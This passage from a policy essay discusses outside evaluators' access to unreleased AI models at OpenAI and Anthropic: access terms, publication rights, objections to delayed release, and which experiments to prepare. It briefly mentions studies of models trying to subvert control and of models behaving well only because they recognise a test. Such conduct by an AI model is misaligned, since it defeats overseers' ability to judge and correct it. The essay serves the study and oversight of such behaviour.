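| OpenAI | Apollo Research (six people) | Four months | Whether models try to subvert control in training, tests or internal use |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks, then about eight more in early 2027 | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
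| OpenAI | METR | – | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | – | Analysis of models' internal workings during training |

The terms of access differ as much as the lengths. METR's team at Anthropic has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. SecureBio has a lower tier of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

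In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's terms for Apollo and Transluce. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI staff only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

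Critics consider this well short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that the company must approve which employees they talk to. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The criticism is fair, but four months is far longer than any pre-release window disclosed so far. A ten-week propensity test would fit and leave about seven weeks to follow up on surprising results.

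Embedded evaluators can also study what models do in real work. A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test, and records of its everyday work show how it behaves without that cue. Evaluators could compare the rate of misconduct in those records with the rate in their own scenarios to learn how far the scenarios can be trusted. The main requirement is skilled staff. Apollo's pilot alone takes 24 person-months, and placing six people at each of the four companies in METR's pilot would require a permanent staff of 24.

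### Objections to longer and deeper access

The AI Futures Project gives the best argument against delaying public release. While a model stays private, the company gets stronger, the public doesn't learn what AI can do, and defenders and outside safety researchers go without a useful tool. Anthropic first used Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later, a delay the project tentatively thinks did more harm than good. The project accepts that delay probably reduces short-term misuse once models pose a real risk of catastrophe. A limited release can also give some defenders early access, though the project thinks most of the benefits require a full release. This is a strong objection to a rule that delays only the launch, but a much weaker one to Amodei's wait, which restricts research use and wouldn't itself stop a company from launching.

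Competition is a harder objection to answer. A company that waits alone gives its rivals time, which may be one reason Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait while recommending 60 to 90 days for everyone. A law would treat domestic rivals alike but wouldn't bind foreign ones. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He wants export controls and talks with China alongside the waiting period. Others think waiting is too weak a remedy. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

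Developers also worry that evaluators will leak secrets. In their earlier paper on model access, Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could leak ways around a model's safeguards, or unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. Temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised rooms reduce the first risk, and a cooling-off period before evaluators work for a competitor reduces the second. These controls are easier to apply on site than remotely. But each restriction has drawbacks. For example, an evaluator who can't see a model's architecture has to take the developer's word that it hasn't changed.

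A longer schedule gives the developer more time to alter the model after testing. Filing a hash makes it possible to check that the released model is the one tested, but it also discourages corrections. If testers find a flaw on day 80 of a 90-day wait, the corrected model has a new hash and must wait another 90 days, so the developer may prefer to leave the flaw in and add a filter. The emergency exception covers only responses to specific incidents. A better rule would let a model with a small correction keep most of the waiting time its predecessor had accumulated if the evaluator compared the two versions and found no important difference, although the evaluator would then have one more judgement to defend.

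Nearly all this access is voluntary. Companies in METR's pilot could withdraw any time before approving the use of their information, and nobody outside would have known. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it contested, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor central. The terms have improved in one respect, since the companies had no right to approve the public report. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators. Only a legal right of access would end evaluators' dependence on the companies' consent, and Amodei's principles for legislation include one. Until then, an evaluator should publish interim findings often enough that a company can't keep a year's work from the public by ending the arrangement.

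### Which experiments to prepare

Short automated tests of capability and propensity are the safest investment because evaluators can run them on a dozen training checkpoints, during a 10-day wait, or at four companies in the same month. They should require few enough resources to repeat every week.

Evaluators doing embedded work need tools for searching huge numbers of internal records, graders validated on real misconduct, and staff who can spend months at one company without a conflict of interest. They also need questions that no outside test can answer, such as whether the model behaves differently when it believes its work is real. These preparations are urgent because the first pilots have already begun.

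Organisers don't need to plan large laboratory trials around pre-release testing yet, because no law guarantees evaluators a long enough window. For now, they can run these trials on public models, and add an unreleased model if a legislature ever guarantees them a 90-day window.
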